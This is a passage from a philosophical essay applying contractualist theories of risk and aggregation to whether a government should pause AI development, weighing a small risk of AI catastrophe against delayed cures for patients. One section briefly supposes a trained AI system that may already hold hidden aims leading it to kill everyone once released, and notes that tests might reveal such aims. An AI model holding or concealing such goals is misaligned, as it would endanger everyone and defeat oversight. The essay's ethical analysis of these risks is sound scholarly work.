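In Gas, either all Californians live or all of them die, so ranking them makes no difference. The worst-off Californian has the same tiny complaint as every other Californian. An ex post contractualist who would take Bob's leg to avoid spinning the wheel therefore has to spare his leg and release the gas, although spinning the wheel and releasing the gas would each kill one Californian on average.

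Steuwer regards this as a serious problem for the ex post view. A death is no less bad for the person who dies because others die too, so it seems the three cases should be equally hard to justify. Ex post contractualists can reach this result only by adding together the tiny complaints in Gas, and then they need to explain why the football fans' complaints shouldn't be added together too. They also accuse ex ante contractualists of neglecting statistical victims, but they do the same in Gas.

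In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) describes a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-ten-thousand chance that eight million New Yorkers will all be killed. Protecting New York would save 800 people on average. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favor the Texans, which Francis thinks is a mistake.

### From m × c to c

None of these cases is about AI, but an AI catastrophe that kills everyone has the same structure as Gas. Going ahead instead of pausing adds p to the probability that any named person will be killed, and the same amount for whoever ends up worst off. The complaint against going ahead is therefore p on both views.

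Deaths from disease during a pause are different, because some people fall ill and others don't. Suppose nobody has fallen ill yet, each person's chance of falling fatally ill during the pause (m) is 2 percent, c is 20 percent, and p is five percentage points. For simplicity, suppose also that every death costs the same number of years, and that AI would produce a cure in time for either all the patients or none.

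On the ex ante view, each person's complaint against the pause is 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.004 of a full complaint against death. The complaint against going ahead is 0.05, more than twelve times as strong, so the government should pause. In a large population, somebody will almost certainly fall fatally ill. On the ex post view, that person's complaint against the pause is 0.2, because the pause would take away a 20 percent chance of survival. This is four times as strong as the complaint against going ahead, so the government should go ahead.

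In general, the ex ante view favors a pause in this population when p exceeds m × c, and the ex post view does so only when p exceeds c. With these numbers, they disagree whenever p is between 0.4 and 20 percentage points, a range that includes many different opinions about how dangerous AI is.

If the patients already know they are ill, m is 1 and the complaint against the pause is 0.2 on both views. But the patients with the best chance of a cure may not be ill yet. Someone who is dying now may have a c of only 1 percent, while someone who will fall ill in the eighth year of a long pause may have a c of 20 percent. With p at five points, no patient who is already dying would have a complaint strong enough to rule out the pause. The later patient would have one, but only on the ex post view.

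The result depends on a cure saving either all the patients or none. If each patient instead had an independent 20 percent chance, AI would almost certainly have saved somebody among millions of patients. Ex post contractualists would have to give that person's complaint almost the full weight of a death, even if all the patients were known in advance.

The risk of smaller AI disasters would strengthen the case against going ahead. Suppose going ahead also adds a 10 percent chance of an accident that kills one person in a thousand. Each person's ex ante complaint rises by only 0.0001, but the worst-off person's ex post complaint rises from 0.05 to about 0.15, which is close to the patient's 0.2. So ex post contractualists have to give surprisingly little weight to the possibility that AI will kill everyone, compared with the possibility that it will kill a few million people.

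### Victims whose fate is already settled

Steuwer rejects both views in their usual forms. He defends objective ex ante contractualism, on which a person's complaint depends on the real chances they face, not on what anybody knows about those chances. In Dust, "the Californian with the predisposition" refers to the same person whatever the government does, and the dust is certain to kill that person. Steuwer therefore gives them a full complaint, even though nobody knows who they are. In Wheel, nothing settles who the victim will be until the ball lands. Every Californian really has an excellent chance of surviving, so Steuwer would let the government spin the wheel and save Bob's leg.

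He argues that a policy has to be justifiable to each person, even if no one finds that person and delivers the justification. Considering people only by name can even be misleading. Suppose a doctor must give the same treatment to two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric, who have different diseases, and she doesn't know who has which. She knows that the treatment will help the patient with one disease at the expense of the patient with the other. But if she considers only their names, each has the same prospects, so their interests seem to coincide.

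Steuwer also discusses a story, which may not be true, about an Allied air base in the Second World War where only one pilot in four survived. Under a proposed plan, half the pilots would have flown one-way missions with more bombs and less fuel while the other half stayed behind, which would have doubled the survival rate. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer thinks the plan would have been just as objectionable if all the pilots had taken off without knowing whose planes carried the bombs. As far as anyone knew, each would have had a 50 percent chance of survival, but half would have been doomed.

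Steuwer doesn't apply his view to AI, but it clearly implies that a person with an undetected tumor that will be fatal without a new drug is in the position of the Californian with the gene. That person's complaint against a pause is c, just as it would be after a diagnosis, so a government could not weaken it by cutting cancer screening. A person who will catch a fatal infection by chance three years from now is more like a Californian under the wheel, and has a complaint of only m × c.

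The next table uses the same numbers as before and gives the strength of each complaint as a fraction of a full complaint against death. The 2 percent figure for people who are ill but undiagnosed is the chance that any named person is one of them.

| | Ex ante | Objective ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, against going ahead | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Diagnosed patient, against the pause | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
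| Ill but undiagnosed, against the pause | 0.004 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Not yet ill, against the pause | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.2 |

Many people are somewhere between the last two rows. Someone with a gene that gives them a 40 percent chance of fatal illness during the pause has a complaint of 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.08, on the objective view. This outweighs the complaint against going ahead, as would the complaint of anyone whose real chance of falling ill was above 25 percent.

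Steuwer argues that these chances can be real even if the laws of physics already determine everything that will happen, including each future patient's fate, because chance depends on the level at which we describe the world. The exact force of a flick may determine how a coin lands, but nobody can choose to flick it with a force between 0.18345 and 0.18348 newtons. At the level of people and their choices, coin tosses and car accidents are still matters of chance, while a tumor that has already formed is not, or at least much less so.

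An AI system's dangerous aims might also be settled before anyone discovers them. Suppose a company has finished training a system, and the evidence suggests a 5 percent probability that it has aims that would lead it to kill everyone after its release. That probability isn't a chance in Steuwer's sense, because the system either has those aims or it doesn't. Everyone may therefore seem to have a full complaint against the release, like the Californian with the gene.

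But in Dust the government knows that somebody has the gene. In the AI case, either everyone is doomed or no one is, and no description picks out a person whom the release is certain to kill. If the mere possibility of dangerous aims were enough for a full complaint, the possibility that a new drug was poisonous to everybody would be enough too. Steuwer also wants contractualism to guide decisions on the evidence people have, so on his view the complaint seems to stay at 0.05.

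Settled aims might still make the complaint somewhat stronger. Steuwer borrows the philosopher John Broome's idea that people who lose a lottery have less to complain about if they could have won. If the system's aims were dangerous all along, nobody it killed ever had a chance of surviving its release. It is unclear how much this should add to the complaint beforehand, when the aims are probably harmless. But tests might reveal aims that a system already has, though not where the ball will land, so a company that released the system without testing it would have less of an excuse.

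### Forbidding ordinary life

If the person who ends up worst off can veto a policy, it is hard to see what anyone may do. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, calls this "moral gridlock", a phrase she takes from Broome. Suikkanen notes that Elizabeth Ashford shares James's objection about aviation and bridge building.

Scanlon's original answer was that people may carry on such activities if they take reasonable precautions. He would interrupt the World Cup to rescue Jones, but he would let a company build new transmission towers to improve reception, even though the work would probably injure some of the builders as badly as Jones. Fried suspects that he relies on a distinction between certain and uncertain harm, and she doubts that this distinction can justify treating the cases differently. If a vaccine kills one person in a million and ten million people receive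 it, each person's risk is tiny, but about ten people will die. Both descriptions fit the same program, so whether it is permissible can't depend on which one we use.

Gridlock may also undermine the comparison between 0.2 and 0.05. Going ahead means building more data centers, and at least one construction worker who would have been safe under a pause will almost certainly die in an accident. On the ex post view, that worker's complaint has nearly the full weight of a death, so it is stronger than the patient's 0.2. But if AI would almost certainly have saved at least one patient, that patient's complaint against the pause also has nearly full weight. The strongest complaints on the two sides are then about equal, and neither depends on the possibility that AI will kill everyone.

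According to Suikkanen, several contractualists reply that useful activities also save lives. A ban on flying would kill people too, they say, so it would face equally serious complaints. This reply may be enough to defend aviation, but it is a weaker defense of luxuries. Francis estimates very roughly that air pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year. Even if the true figure is much lower, making the systems probably kills at least one person. No passenger gains anything comparable to a life from watching a film, so an ex post contractualist apparently has to ban the systems.

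Fried doesn't think contractualists can avoid this problem by returning to the ex ante view. People who don't know how a principle will affect them will usually prefer the one with the best average results, so ex ante contractualists end up close to the cost-benefit analysis they wanted to avoid. She allows for exceptions when people know in advance that they face unusual risks, but thinks such cases are rare. A pause is one of these exceptions, because patients with a terminal diagnosis know that they are likely to lose more from it than other people.

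### Overruling what everyone wants

In the population where nobody has fallen ill yet, a pause lowers each person's chance of survival by 0.4 percentage points but also raises it by five. Everyone therefore has good reason to want the pause, and the ex ante Pareto principle recommends it. Ex post contractualism forbids it for the sake of someone who will later fall ill, even though that person now has as much reason to want it as everyone else.

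Steuwer argues that the ex post view also makes the size of a population matter when it shouldn't. In his example, polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical that gives each resident an independent one-in-forty-million chance of death. The chance that the chemical will kill somebody in the state is 63 percent, which seems too high a risk to take to save fingers. In Santa Barbara County, with 450,000 residents, the chance is only about 1 percent. So on the ex post view, it would be wrong for the state to use the chemical but permissible for counties of that size to each use it, although the effect on every resident is the same.

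The same thing happens with the pause. In a village of 14 people, the chance that somebody falls fatally ill is about 25 percent, and the ex post complaint against the pause is 0.049. That is slightly less than the 0.05 complaint against going ahead, so the village should pause. If one more person moves in, the complaint against the pause rises to 0.052 and the village should go ahead, even though nobody's own prospects have changed.

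Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve defend the ex post view by arguing that people's agreement counts for little if it depends on ignorance. A guardian of the whole population's interests would know that some people will fall ill, and that those people would reject the pause if they knew they were in that group. Steuwer accepts this reply when the victims' fate is already settled, as it is for people with undetected tumors. But if illness is a matter of real chance, a person could know every fact about themselves and still want the pause.

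Francis asks who holds the strong complaint. Suppose 99 million people must each take one ticket in a lottery with 100 million tickets, and whoever holds the winning ticket will die. You can either stop the lottery or save 99 million other people from a broken finger each. There is a 99 percent chance that somebody will die, so an ex post contractualist has to stop the lottery. If only Bill had to enter, with one ticket, it would clearly be permissible to save the fingers instead. Yet Bill's own risk is the same in both lotteries. Either his complaint becomes stronger because other people are also at risk, or the strong complaint belongs to nobody in particular. Francis thinks both possibilities conflict with the separateness of persons, which was the reason for not adding complaints together.

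This is a powerful objection to the ex post view of Wheel. As Steuwer points out, if the government takes Bob Johnson's leg instead of spinning the wheel, Bob can never learn for whose sake he lost it. Illness is different, because people will fall ill whether or not there is a pause. If the government goes ahead and exposes everyone to a greater risk of catastrophe, a healthy person could eventually meet one of the patients for whose sake it did so. Each patient still had a complaint of only 0.004 when the government decided, but the ex post contractualist is at least talking about people who will exist.

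An ex ante contractualist could also make some allowance for those patients. Steuwer suggests in *One-by-One* that when one person's gain causes another's loss, both have an extra complaint beforehand against the risk that someone else will gain at their expense. A pause arguably fits this description, since the halt that protects the healthy also delays a cure for the sick. But the extra complaint would have to make a complaint of 0.004 more than twelve times as strong to outweigh one of 0.05, and Steuwer thinks it can be decisive only when everyone's expected gain is modest.

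### Complaining of the harm and the risk

Suikkanen tries to combine the two views in a "risk-acknowledging" version of ex post contractualism, which lets people complain about both what actually happens to them and the risks they had to live under. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can still complain about the danger. If it does fire, Smith has two complaints, and a contractualist may add them together because they belong to the same person.

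Suikkanen uses this to argue that the risky vaccine is permissible in Mass Vaccination. A child who dies from the risky vaccine has the worst outcome, but faced only a very small risk of it. With the safe vaccine, a paralyzed child can complain both about the paralysis and about having been certain to suffer it. If the complaints about risk are strong enough, the paralyzed child's combined complaint is stronger than that of the child who dies.

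Suppose that living under a risk counts w times as much as the harm it causes on average. The patient's complaint against the pause is then 0.2 + 0.004w, and the complaint against going ahead is 0.05 + 0.05w. The two are equal when w is about 3.3, and the government should pause if w is higher. With Rüger's values for the vaccines, w has to be just over 3 to permit the risky one, so a contractualist who wants to permit that vaccine is already close to favoring the pause.

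Probably no risk deserves so much weight. If w is 3, being paralyzed by a vaccine that was certain to paralyze you gives you a complaint four times as strong as the paralysis alone would. Suikkanen doesn't fix the weight. He points out that some version of his view will match the right verdicts, whatever they are, and he counts this in its favor. But a government that doesn't yet know whether to pause can't tell which version gives the right verdict.

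## Whether many weaker complaints can outweigh one stronger complaint

Under pairwise comparison, one patient's 20 percent chance of a cure can outweigh an extra 5 percent risk of death for each of eight billion people. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to let complaints add up, at least sometimes.

Tomlin (2017), in *On limited aggregation*, uses two choices to distinguish the possible views. In the first, you can save either one person from death or a larger number from paralysis. In the second, the larger group faces only a mild headache. On full aggregation, you should save the larger group in both cases if it is large enough. If complaints never add up, you should always save the dying person. Many people think that enough cases of paralysis can outweigh a death but that no number of headaches can, and partial aggregation is an attempt to justify both judgments.

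Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues against full aggregation with the case Late Train. An unconscious man is lying on the track in front of a driverless train, and a bystander can stop it with a remote brake, which will make every passenger somewhat late. Curran thinks the bystander must stop the train however many passengers there are, much as Jones's colleagues must cut the signal in Transmitter Room. She appeals to the separateness of persons and adds that weighing lateness against the man's life seems disrespectful to him. But she finds it appropriate to add complaints together when choosing between saving one person from death and saving ten from quadriplegia.

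The best-known version of partial aggregation is Alex Voorhoeve's. On his account, a complaint is stronger the more a person stands to lose and the worse off that person would otherwise be. A complaint is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest complaint competing with it. A decision-maker ignores the irrelevant complaints, adds up the rest according to their strength, and chooses the option that satisfies the largest total. If quadriplegia counts for 0.8 of a death, the complaints of ten people facing it total 8, against 1 for the dying person. The train passengers' complaints are irrelevant, so they are not counted.

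Voorhoeve explains relevance by asking what people may refuse to give up for each other. People may care more about their own lives than about strangers' lives, so nobody has to accept quadriplegia to save a stranger. But it would be wrong to let a stranger die to avoid a headache. People with headaches therefore can't press that complaint against a dying person, even if there are a million of them.

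Scanlon wrote in 1998 that numbers may count when the lesser harm is serious enough to be relevant to the greater one. It is harder to explain why contractualists may say this, since they are supposed to compare people one by one. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author suggest an explanation in Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF*. It starts from Scanlon's argument for saving two people instead of one. If rescuers treated the case as one against one, the second person could complain that their presence had made no difference. Now suppose rescuers can save either Nora from death or one other person from paraplegia. They should save Nora. But each further person who would be paralyzed can demand, on their own behalf, that rescuers move somewhat closer to saving the group, perhaps by giving it a chance in a lottery. Eventually the group is large enough that rescuers must simply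 save it.

### Ten patients or a hundred million people

Curran's main case, Catastrophic Risk, resembles the choice about a pause. Arthur, a philanthropist, can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who will otherwise die, or fund AI security research in a country of a hundred million people, who face a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. The research would halve that risk, saving 50 people on average, so under full aggregation, Arthur should fund the research.

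Curran argues that all four ways of limiting aggregation require treating the patients. The verdict is easiest to reach by combining the ex ante view with pairwise comparison. Without treatment, each patient would lose an almost certain rescue, while treating them would deny each of the hundred million a one-in-two-million improvement in their chance of survival.

Partial aggregation could reverse this only if those tiny complaints were relevant. Curran adapts Voorhoeve's explanation into a sacrifice test. Your complaint is relevant to another person's only if you may keep what you have at stake and let that person suffer the greater harm. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a fairly dangerous road, with nobody else around to help. Crossing carries a very small risk that a car will kill him. He must cross, so a complaint about such a small risk is irrelevant to one about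 a likely death. Some people have told Curran they would judge differently if Harry had to save the child by entering an abstract lottery with a tiny chance of death. She thinks everyday cases like the road are a better guide to policy.

The ex post verdicts depend on the fact that an AI catastrophe kills everyone together. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, illustrates this with a ship and a disease, which work like Gas and Guns. Reducing the chance that a ship carrying a thousand people will sink by 0.1 percentage points gives only a 0.1 percent chance of saving anyone. Giving a thousand sick people a medicine that independently reduces each person's risk of death by the same amount gives about a 63 percent chance of saving at least one of them. Both actions save one person on average.

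If the hundred million people in Arthur's case faced independent risks, the research would almost certainly save dozens of them. Arthur could then tell the ten patients that he had let them die to save about 50 others, and Curran accepts that ex post partial aggregation would support him. In the actual case, the research has a one in two million chance of saving all hundred million people, and otherwise it saves nobody. Each of them therefore has a complaint of one two-millionth of a death, which is far weaker than a patient's in a pairwise comparison. Curran thinks partial aggregation can't help either, because Arthur would be letting ten people die while almost certain that he was saving nobody.

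Kacper Kowalczyk suggested to Curran that ex post partial aggregation might avoid this result by judging relevance before discounting. A death in a catastrophe is relevant to a death from disease, so if Arthur counted all hundred million deaths as relevant and only then multiplied by their probability, he would get 50 against 10 and fund the research. Curran replies that this order would make a sensible flight path impermissible. Suppose a new route saves many passengers a great deal of time but exposes the one inhabitant of a remote island to a tiny risk of being killed by a falling plane. If relevance is judged before discounting, the passengers' convenience is irrelevant to the islander's death, however unlikely that death is.

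Curran also considers whether her argument works only because the initial danger in Arthur's case is so small. She replies that it depends on how much of the danger he can remove. She is arguing against longtermism, and she thinks people can rarely do much about what happens thousands of years from now, whether the dangers then are large or small. She allows that future people who face a very large risk might deserve some extra priority because they can expect to be so badly off.

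Curran doesn't think the result clearly favors helping the ten patients. A reader might conclude that contractualists should neglect catastrophic risks, or that a theory with this implication must be wrong. She thinks a plausible theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risks, but she suspects that no consistent theory can do both.

### Can a risk be too small to count?

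Francis denies that a complaint is irrelevant just because the risk behind it is tiny. Suppose 800 of New York's eight million people, chosen at random, will die unless you save them, but if you do, a Californian named Ted will die. Francis thinks you should obviously save the 800. Each New Yorker has only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being chosen, so complaints about risks that small must be relevant even against Ted's certain death. But whether a person's complaint is relevant should depend on what that person has at stake, not on what happens to other people. The complaints should therefore still be relevant if there is instead a one-in-ten-thousand chance that all the New Yorkers die, and otherwise none do.

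Francis distinguishes between a complaint's ability to remain relevant when it competes with someone else's and its ability to make weaker complaints irrelevant. On his view, a complaint about a small risk of death remains relevant just as well as a complaint about certain death would, since the person might die. But because the death is improbable, the complaint is poor at making weaker ones irrelevant. The islander's complaint therefore doesn't make the passengers' complaints irrelevant, and Curran's flight path goes ahead. In Arthur's case, the hundred million complaints all count, and he should fund the research.

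Francis also denies that this would disrespect the people who face certain death. He thinks a government that protects eight million people from a small risk of being killed may be making a mistake, but it isn't treating the lives it fails to save as trivial.

Francis's argument has a problem that Curran's avoids. Harry must cross the road, which suggests that his tiny risk has no weight against the child's life, yet Francis has to say that a million such risks could together outweigh it. A defender of Francis can reply that a million such risks add up to a real chance of one or more deaths, while a million headaches never amount to anything worse than headaches. Otsuka gave the same reason for sparing the unknown Californian. This reply is most persuasive when the risks are independent and somebody is likely to die. It is weaker in Arthur's case, because he can be almost certain that nobody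 will die.

### From one in two million to one in twenty

The dispute between Curran and Francis matters less for a pause than it first seems, because p could be far larger than the one-in-two-million risk that Arthur could remove. Francis cites a rate of roughly one fatal injury per ten million car trips in the United States, so a person accepts about as much risk as Arthur could remove by taking five trips. Nobody could reasonably refuse to drive five times to save a life. If p is five percentage points, each person's complaint against going ahead is 100,000 times as strong as a complaint about those five trips, and corresponds to half a million trips.

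The competing complaint is also weaker than in Curran's case. Arthur's patients will almost certainly live if he helps them, whereas the patient who wants AI development to continue has at most a 20 percent chance of living. To apply the sacrifice test, suppose a child has fallen through the ice on a lake and a man on the shore could try to reach her. He would have a 20 percent chance of saving her and a 5 percent chance of drowning. People would call him a hero for trying, but hardly anyone would say he did wrong by staying on the shore, even though trying would save more lives on average than it would lose.

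So a healthy person's complaint passes the test. Curran states the test as a necessary condition for relevance, and it may not be sufficient. But on Voorhoeve's explanation, a person's complaint is relevant because they may refuse to make the sacrifice, and it is hard to see what else a one-in-twenty risk of death would need to be relevant. The man could probably also refuse if he were certain to save the child, which matters for ex post contractualists who think AI is almost certain to save at least some patients.

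Her other arguments apply to a pause with less force. She objects that nobody would experience the sum of many small risks. That is also true of many 5 percent risks, but nobody experiences the sum of ten cases of quadriplegia either, and she is willing to add those. She also objects that Arthur can't expect to save anyone. A government that paused could likewise be 95 percent sure that it was saving nobody from an AI catastrophe. But if a cure would save either all the patients or none, a government that went ahead could be 80 percent sure that it was saving nobody from disease. Neither government could honestly tell the people who lost out that their sacrifice would probably save a life.

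Fischer and his co-author reached a similar conclusion about AI in a Rethink Priorities paper about charitable giving. They argue that contractualists should usually give to charities like the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets, instead of trying to prevent human extinction, because nets make a larger difference to the people who benefit most. Their central case involves Amy, who has a 50 percent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 others who each have a 1 percent chance. You can remove Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives on average and helping Amy would save half a life, but Fischer and his co-author think a contractualist should probably help Amy.

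Amy's complaint is 50 times as strong as each of the others, while the patient's is only four times as strong as a healthy person's. Rethink Priorities would help the larger group when the risks are closer, such as 50 percent for Amy and 49 percent for each of a thousand people. The patient's four-to-one ratio falls between these two cases, and the argument for helping Amy doesn't show which one it resembles more.

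Fischer and his co-author concede that preventing an AI catastrophe would clearly be better than distributing nets if the danger to people now alive were high enough and a donor could reduce it enough. They doubt that most people should believe this, partly because a typical effort might lower the risk of extinction by only one part in ten thousand. A p of five percentage points is 500 times as large, which is plausible because a donor can pay for a few researchers, while a worldwide pause would stop the whole industry. Moreno also makes an exception for extinction risks that people have a good enough chance of reducing, although she goes further than Curran and rejects any adding up of different people's complaints.

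Moreno starts from a case by the philosopher John Taurek, in which a supply of medicine could save either David, who needs all of it, or five people who need a fifth each. Saving the five is better for each of them and worse for David, but Taurek denied that it is better for anybody that five survive instead of one. Moreno follows the philosopher Weyma Lübbe, who would toss a coin to give all six the largest equal chance of survival. When people have different amounts at stake, Moreno would either help the person with the strongest complaint or hold a lottery weighted in that person's favor.

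A lottery weighted by the strength of individual complaints would give going ahead an 80 percent chance and a pause a 20 percent chance. Each patient would then have a 16 percent chance of a cure, and each healthy person would face an extra risk of 4 percentage points, a bad result for the healthy majority. It is hard to imagine a government deciding this way, but the lottery shows how a decision could reflect the strength of each person's complaint without counting how many people share it.

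### Adding up the deaths

If the healthy person's complaint is relevant, a government has to count how many people have such a complaint. Five people who each face a 5 percent risk have more at stake together than one patient with a 20 percent chance of a cure. Carla's net complaint was 7.90 years of life and Ana's was 2.94, so the complaints of three people like Ana would together outweigh Carla's.

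For the whole world, suppose again that p is five percentage points, c is 20 percent, and the pause lasts five years. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so the pause would prevent 410 million deaths from an AI catastrophe on average (0.05 × 8.2 billion). At Bostrom's rate of 170,000 deaths a day, about 310 million people would die of disease, aging and other causes in five years. If AI would have saved a fifth of them, the pause would lead to about 62 million deaths. It would prevent more than six deaths for each one it caused.

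The totals are equal when p is 62 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points. This break-even value is proportional to c. If AI would have saved only 1 percent of the people who die during the pause, a p of 0.04 points would be enough to justify the pause. If AI would have saved all 310 million, p would have to exceed 3.8 points, still below the five assumed here. This calculation favors the patients' side, because Bostrom's figure includes deaths from accidents and violence, which a drug can't prevent. Counting years of life instead of deaths would further strengthen the case for the pause if lifespans stayed ordinary, since most people who die of disease are old.

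If p is only 0.1 percentage points, however, the pause prevents 8.2 million deaths on average, far fewer than 62 million, so even full aggregation favors going ahead.

The break-even point of 0.76 points is also the product of m and c for an average person, who has a 3.8 percent chance of dying within the five years and a 20 percent chance of being saved if so. Adding up everyone's deaths therefore favors the same policy as asking which one gives the better chance of survival to a person of average health who doesn't know whether they will fall ill. Fried suspected that ex ante contractualism would end up close to cost-benefit analysis, and this is true for people who don't know that they are ill.

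For patients who do know, the verdict depends on how strong a complaint must be to count. The next table assumes that c is 20 percent, that everyone who will die during the pause already has a diagnosis, and that all deaths are equally bad.

| Which complaints the government adds up | Pause justified if p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 20 points |
| Those at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing complaint | 2 points |
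| Those at least a hundredth as strong | 0.76 points |
| All | 0.76 points |

With p at five points, only a complete ban on adding complaints together or a strict enough form of partial aggregation favors the patient. One such form would ignore every complaint less than a third as strong as its strongest competitor. That rule would be hard to reconcile with the case of the man on the shore, who may refuse a risk a quarter as large as the chance he could give the child.

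The patient's case is stronger on the ex post view if patients' chances of being saved are independent, because the strongest complaints against the pause then have nearly full weight. If a complaint counts only when it is at least a tenth as strong as the one it opposes, p would have to be about 10 points for healthy people's complaints to count.

On these numbers, limiting aggregation favors the patient, and adding complaints together favors the pause. The World Cup case might suggest the reverse, but there adding complaints together supports a trivial interest, whereas here the people in the majority also have their lives at stake.

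### Lockdowns as a precedent

Governments faced a similar choice during the COVID-19 pandemic, when restrictions meant to protect people from infection also delayed the diagnosis and treatment of cancer. John and Curran (2021) argue in *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* that contractualism handles such choices better than cost-benefit analysis does. They imagine a cost-benefit analysis that narrowly favors a lockdown until a representative of the Costa coffee chain presents survey evidence that huge numbers of people are slightly frustrated at missing their daily coffee. Counting that frustration would tip the balance against the lockdown, but John and Curran think the government should ignore it, however many people feel it. A contractualist could likewise ignore the annoyance of people who would have to wait five years for a better chatbot because of an AI pause.

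Delayed cancer treatment is different because lives are at stake on both sides. An older person who faces a high risk from the virus can object to lifting the lockdown, and someone who may have undiagnosed cancer can object to keeping it. If the risks are close, such as 10 and 15 percent, John and Curran let the number of people on each side count. In their example, lifting the lockdown leaves a million older people with complaints of strength 0.4, and keeping it leaves 500,000 potential cancer patients with complaints of strength 0.7. The complaints total 400,000 for the older people and 350,000 for the potential cancer patients, so the lockdown should stay, even though each potential cancer patient has a stronger complaint than any older person.

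A pause with a p of 0.05 and a c of 0.2 has the same form, but the gap between individual complaints is wider and the majority is much larger. John and Curran would also say that if a lockdown delays diagnosis for a few people at very high risk, their complaints may count. But if it slightly raises the risk for a very large number, those complaints may be irrelevant next to the danger from the virus, even if as many people die. On this approach, people who are healthy now but will fall ill during a pause would add little to the case against it.

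The precedent is weaker in two respects. Epidemiologists could use data from millions of cases to estimate the risk of infection, while estimates of p are largely personal judgments. A lockdown was also sure to prevent some deaths from the virus, so a government could tell cancer patients that other people would live because of the lockdown. People might never know whether a pause had prevented anything.

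### Does partial aggregation make sense?

Partial aggregation matches many people's judgments about simple cases, but it has trouble with groups whose members have different amounts at stake. Under this view, a complaint counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing complaint. Tomlin points out that "strongest competing complaint" could mean the strongest complaint anyone has or the strongest one on the other side.

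Suppose a severe impairment is relevant to death, a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one, and a mild impairment is not relevant to death. You can save one person from death or ten people from severe impairment, and ten are enough to outweigh the death. Now add ten people with mild impairments to each side. If a complaint only needs to be relevant to those on the other side, the ten added to the dying person's side count because they compete with severe impairments, while the ten added to the larger group don't because they compete with a death. Adding identical people to both sides therefore strengthens only the dying person's side. Tomlin argues that measuring every complaint against the strongest one overall also leads to implausible results.

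A pause divides people into mixed groups like these. Those who want AI development to continue include patients with fatal diseases and people with psoriasis. Years of psoriasis might be relevant to a healthy person's 5 percent risk of death but not to a dying patient's 20 percent chance of life. If so, the two readings differ on whether people with psoriasis add to the case against a pause. They would probably not change the result with p at five points and such a large majority on the other side, but they could if p were close to one point.

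Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, answers a related argument that Joe Horton made in 2018. A hospital can send its resources to one of two wards. Ward A has a dying man, and Ward B has a thousand people who will each lose a finger. Lost fingers are irrelevant when a life is at stake, so the resources go to Ward A. Just before they arrive, a hundred people who may each lose a limb are admitted to Ward A, and five more to Ward B. Some versions of partial aggregation now compare the dying man with the five limbs in Ward B and conclude that the limbs outweigh his death. They then compare the hundred limbs in Ward A with the thousand fingers in Ward B and conclude that the fingers outweigh the limbs. The hospital therefore switches to Ward B, even though Ward A received far more of the new patients. Hart agrees that this is absurd and thinks partial aggregationists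 should drop any version that allows it.

They then have to accept a different odd result. Taken separately, five lost limbs outweigh one death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh a hundred cases of paraplegia. But if the two winning groups are combined and weighed against the two losing groups combined, the losing groups should win. Hart shows that every version of partial aggregation has this consequence, but he doesn't find it very troubling. A football team can lose even though each of its players is better than the opponent in the same position, because players affect one another. Complaints can also affect one another. When the death is combined with the cases of paraplegia, the thousand lost fingers are weighed against a death and no longer count.

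Repeated risks create a further problem for partial aggregation. It seems fine to drive to a pharmacy to buy aspirin for somebody's migraine, despite a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian. At the rate Francis cites, ten million such trips would cure ten million migraines and cause about one fatal injury. Partial aggregation was supposed to forbid that trade, yet each trip is permissible. In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses risk to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate.

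Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that the same conflict arises when all the outcomes are certain, so risk isn't essential to Horton's argument. Wu argues that partial aggregation really conflicts with certain principles about how choices made at different times should fit together, and that those principles are doubtful for independent reasons. Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, thinks the mistake is to treat every risk alike. In some cases, people who might be harmed have a duty to waive their objections for the sake of others, so nobody's complaints conflict and the ex ante view is the right one. Pedestrians arguably have such a duty to people who need to drive, but a dying patient hardly has a duty to waive a claim to a cure.

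Even if Wu is right, a government that reviews a pause every month faces this problem in practice. If the five-point reduction in risk builds up evenly over 60 months, each month lowers everyone's risk by about 0.08 points, or one in 1,200. Each month also delays cures, so about five million patients each lose a 20 percent chance of survival. A patient's complaint against the next month is therefore 240 times as strong as a healthy person's complaint against stopping. Under a rule that excludes complaints less than a hundredth as strong as those they compete with, the government must end the pause. But if it considers all five years together, the ratio is four to one, and the same rule requires it to continue. Full aggregation avoids this problem because each month prevents about 6.8 million deaths on average and causes about one million, the same ratio as for the whole pause.

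A partial aggregationist could insist on judging the five years together, since Scanlon's test applies to principles and a principle can cover a whole pause. But under Frick's decomposition test, a government must be able to justify each stage to everyone at the time it carries out that stage. Someone who accepts both that test and a fixed threshold for which complaints are relevant might have to approve a five-year pause as a whole while rejecting each month of it.

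## Imposing a risk, blocking a cure, and acting without consent

So far, a percentage point of a person's chance of survival has counted the same however they lose it. In the running example, a healthy person loses five points because AI companies expose everyone to a catastrophe, and a patient loses 20 because a pause stops research that might have saved them. Many people think endangering someone is harder to justify than failing to save them. If it is more than four times as hard to justify, the healthy person has the stronger complaint, even when the government compares people one by one. The patient can reply that a government that bans research does more than fail to save someone.

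### Doing harm and allowing it

Five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by driving over a man who is lying in the road with a broken leg. Driving on would kill him, and stopping would allow the five to drown. Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State* uses this case, called Driver, to illustrate the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Most people think you must stop, apparently because the duty not to kill outweighs the duty to save, even when five lives are at stake. Hosein thinks a police officer or firefighter on duty must also stop.

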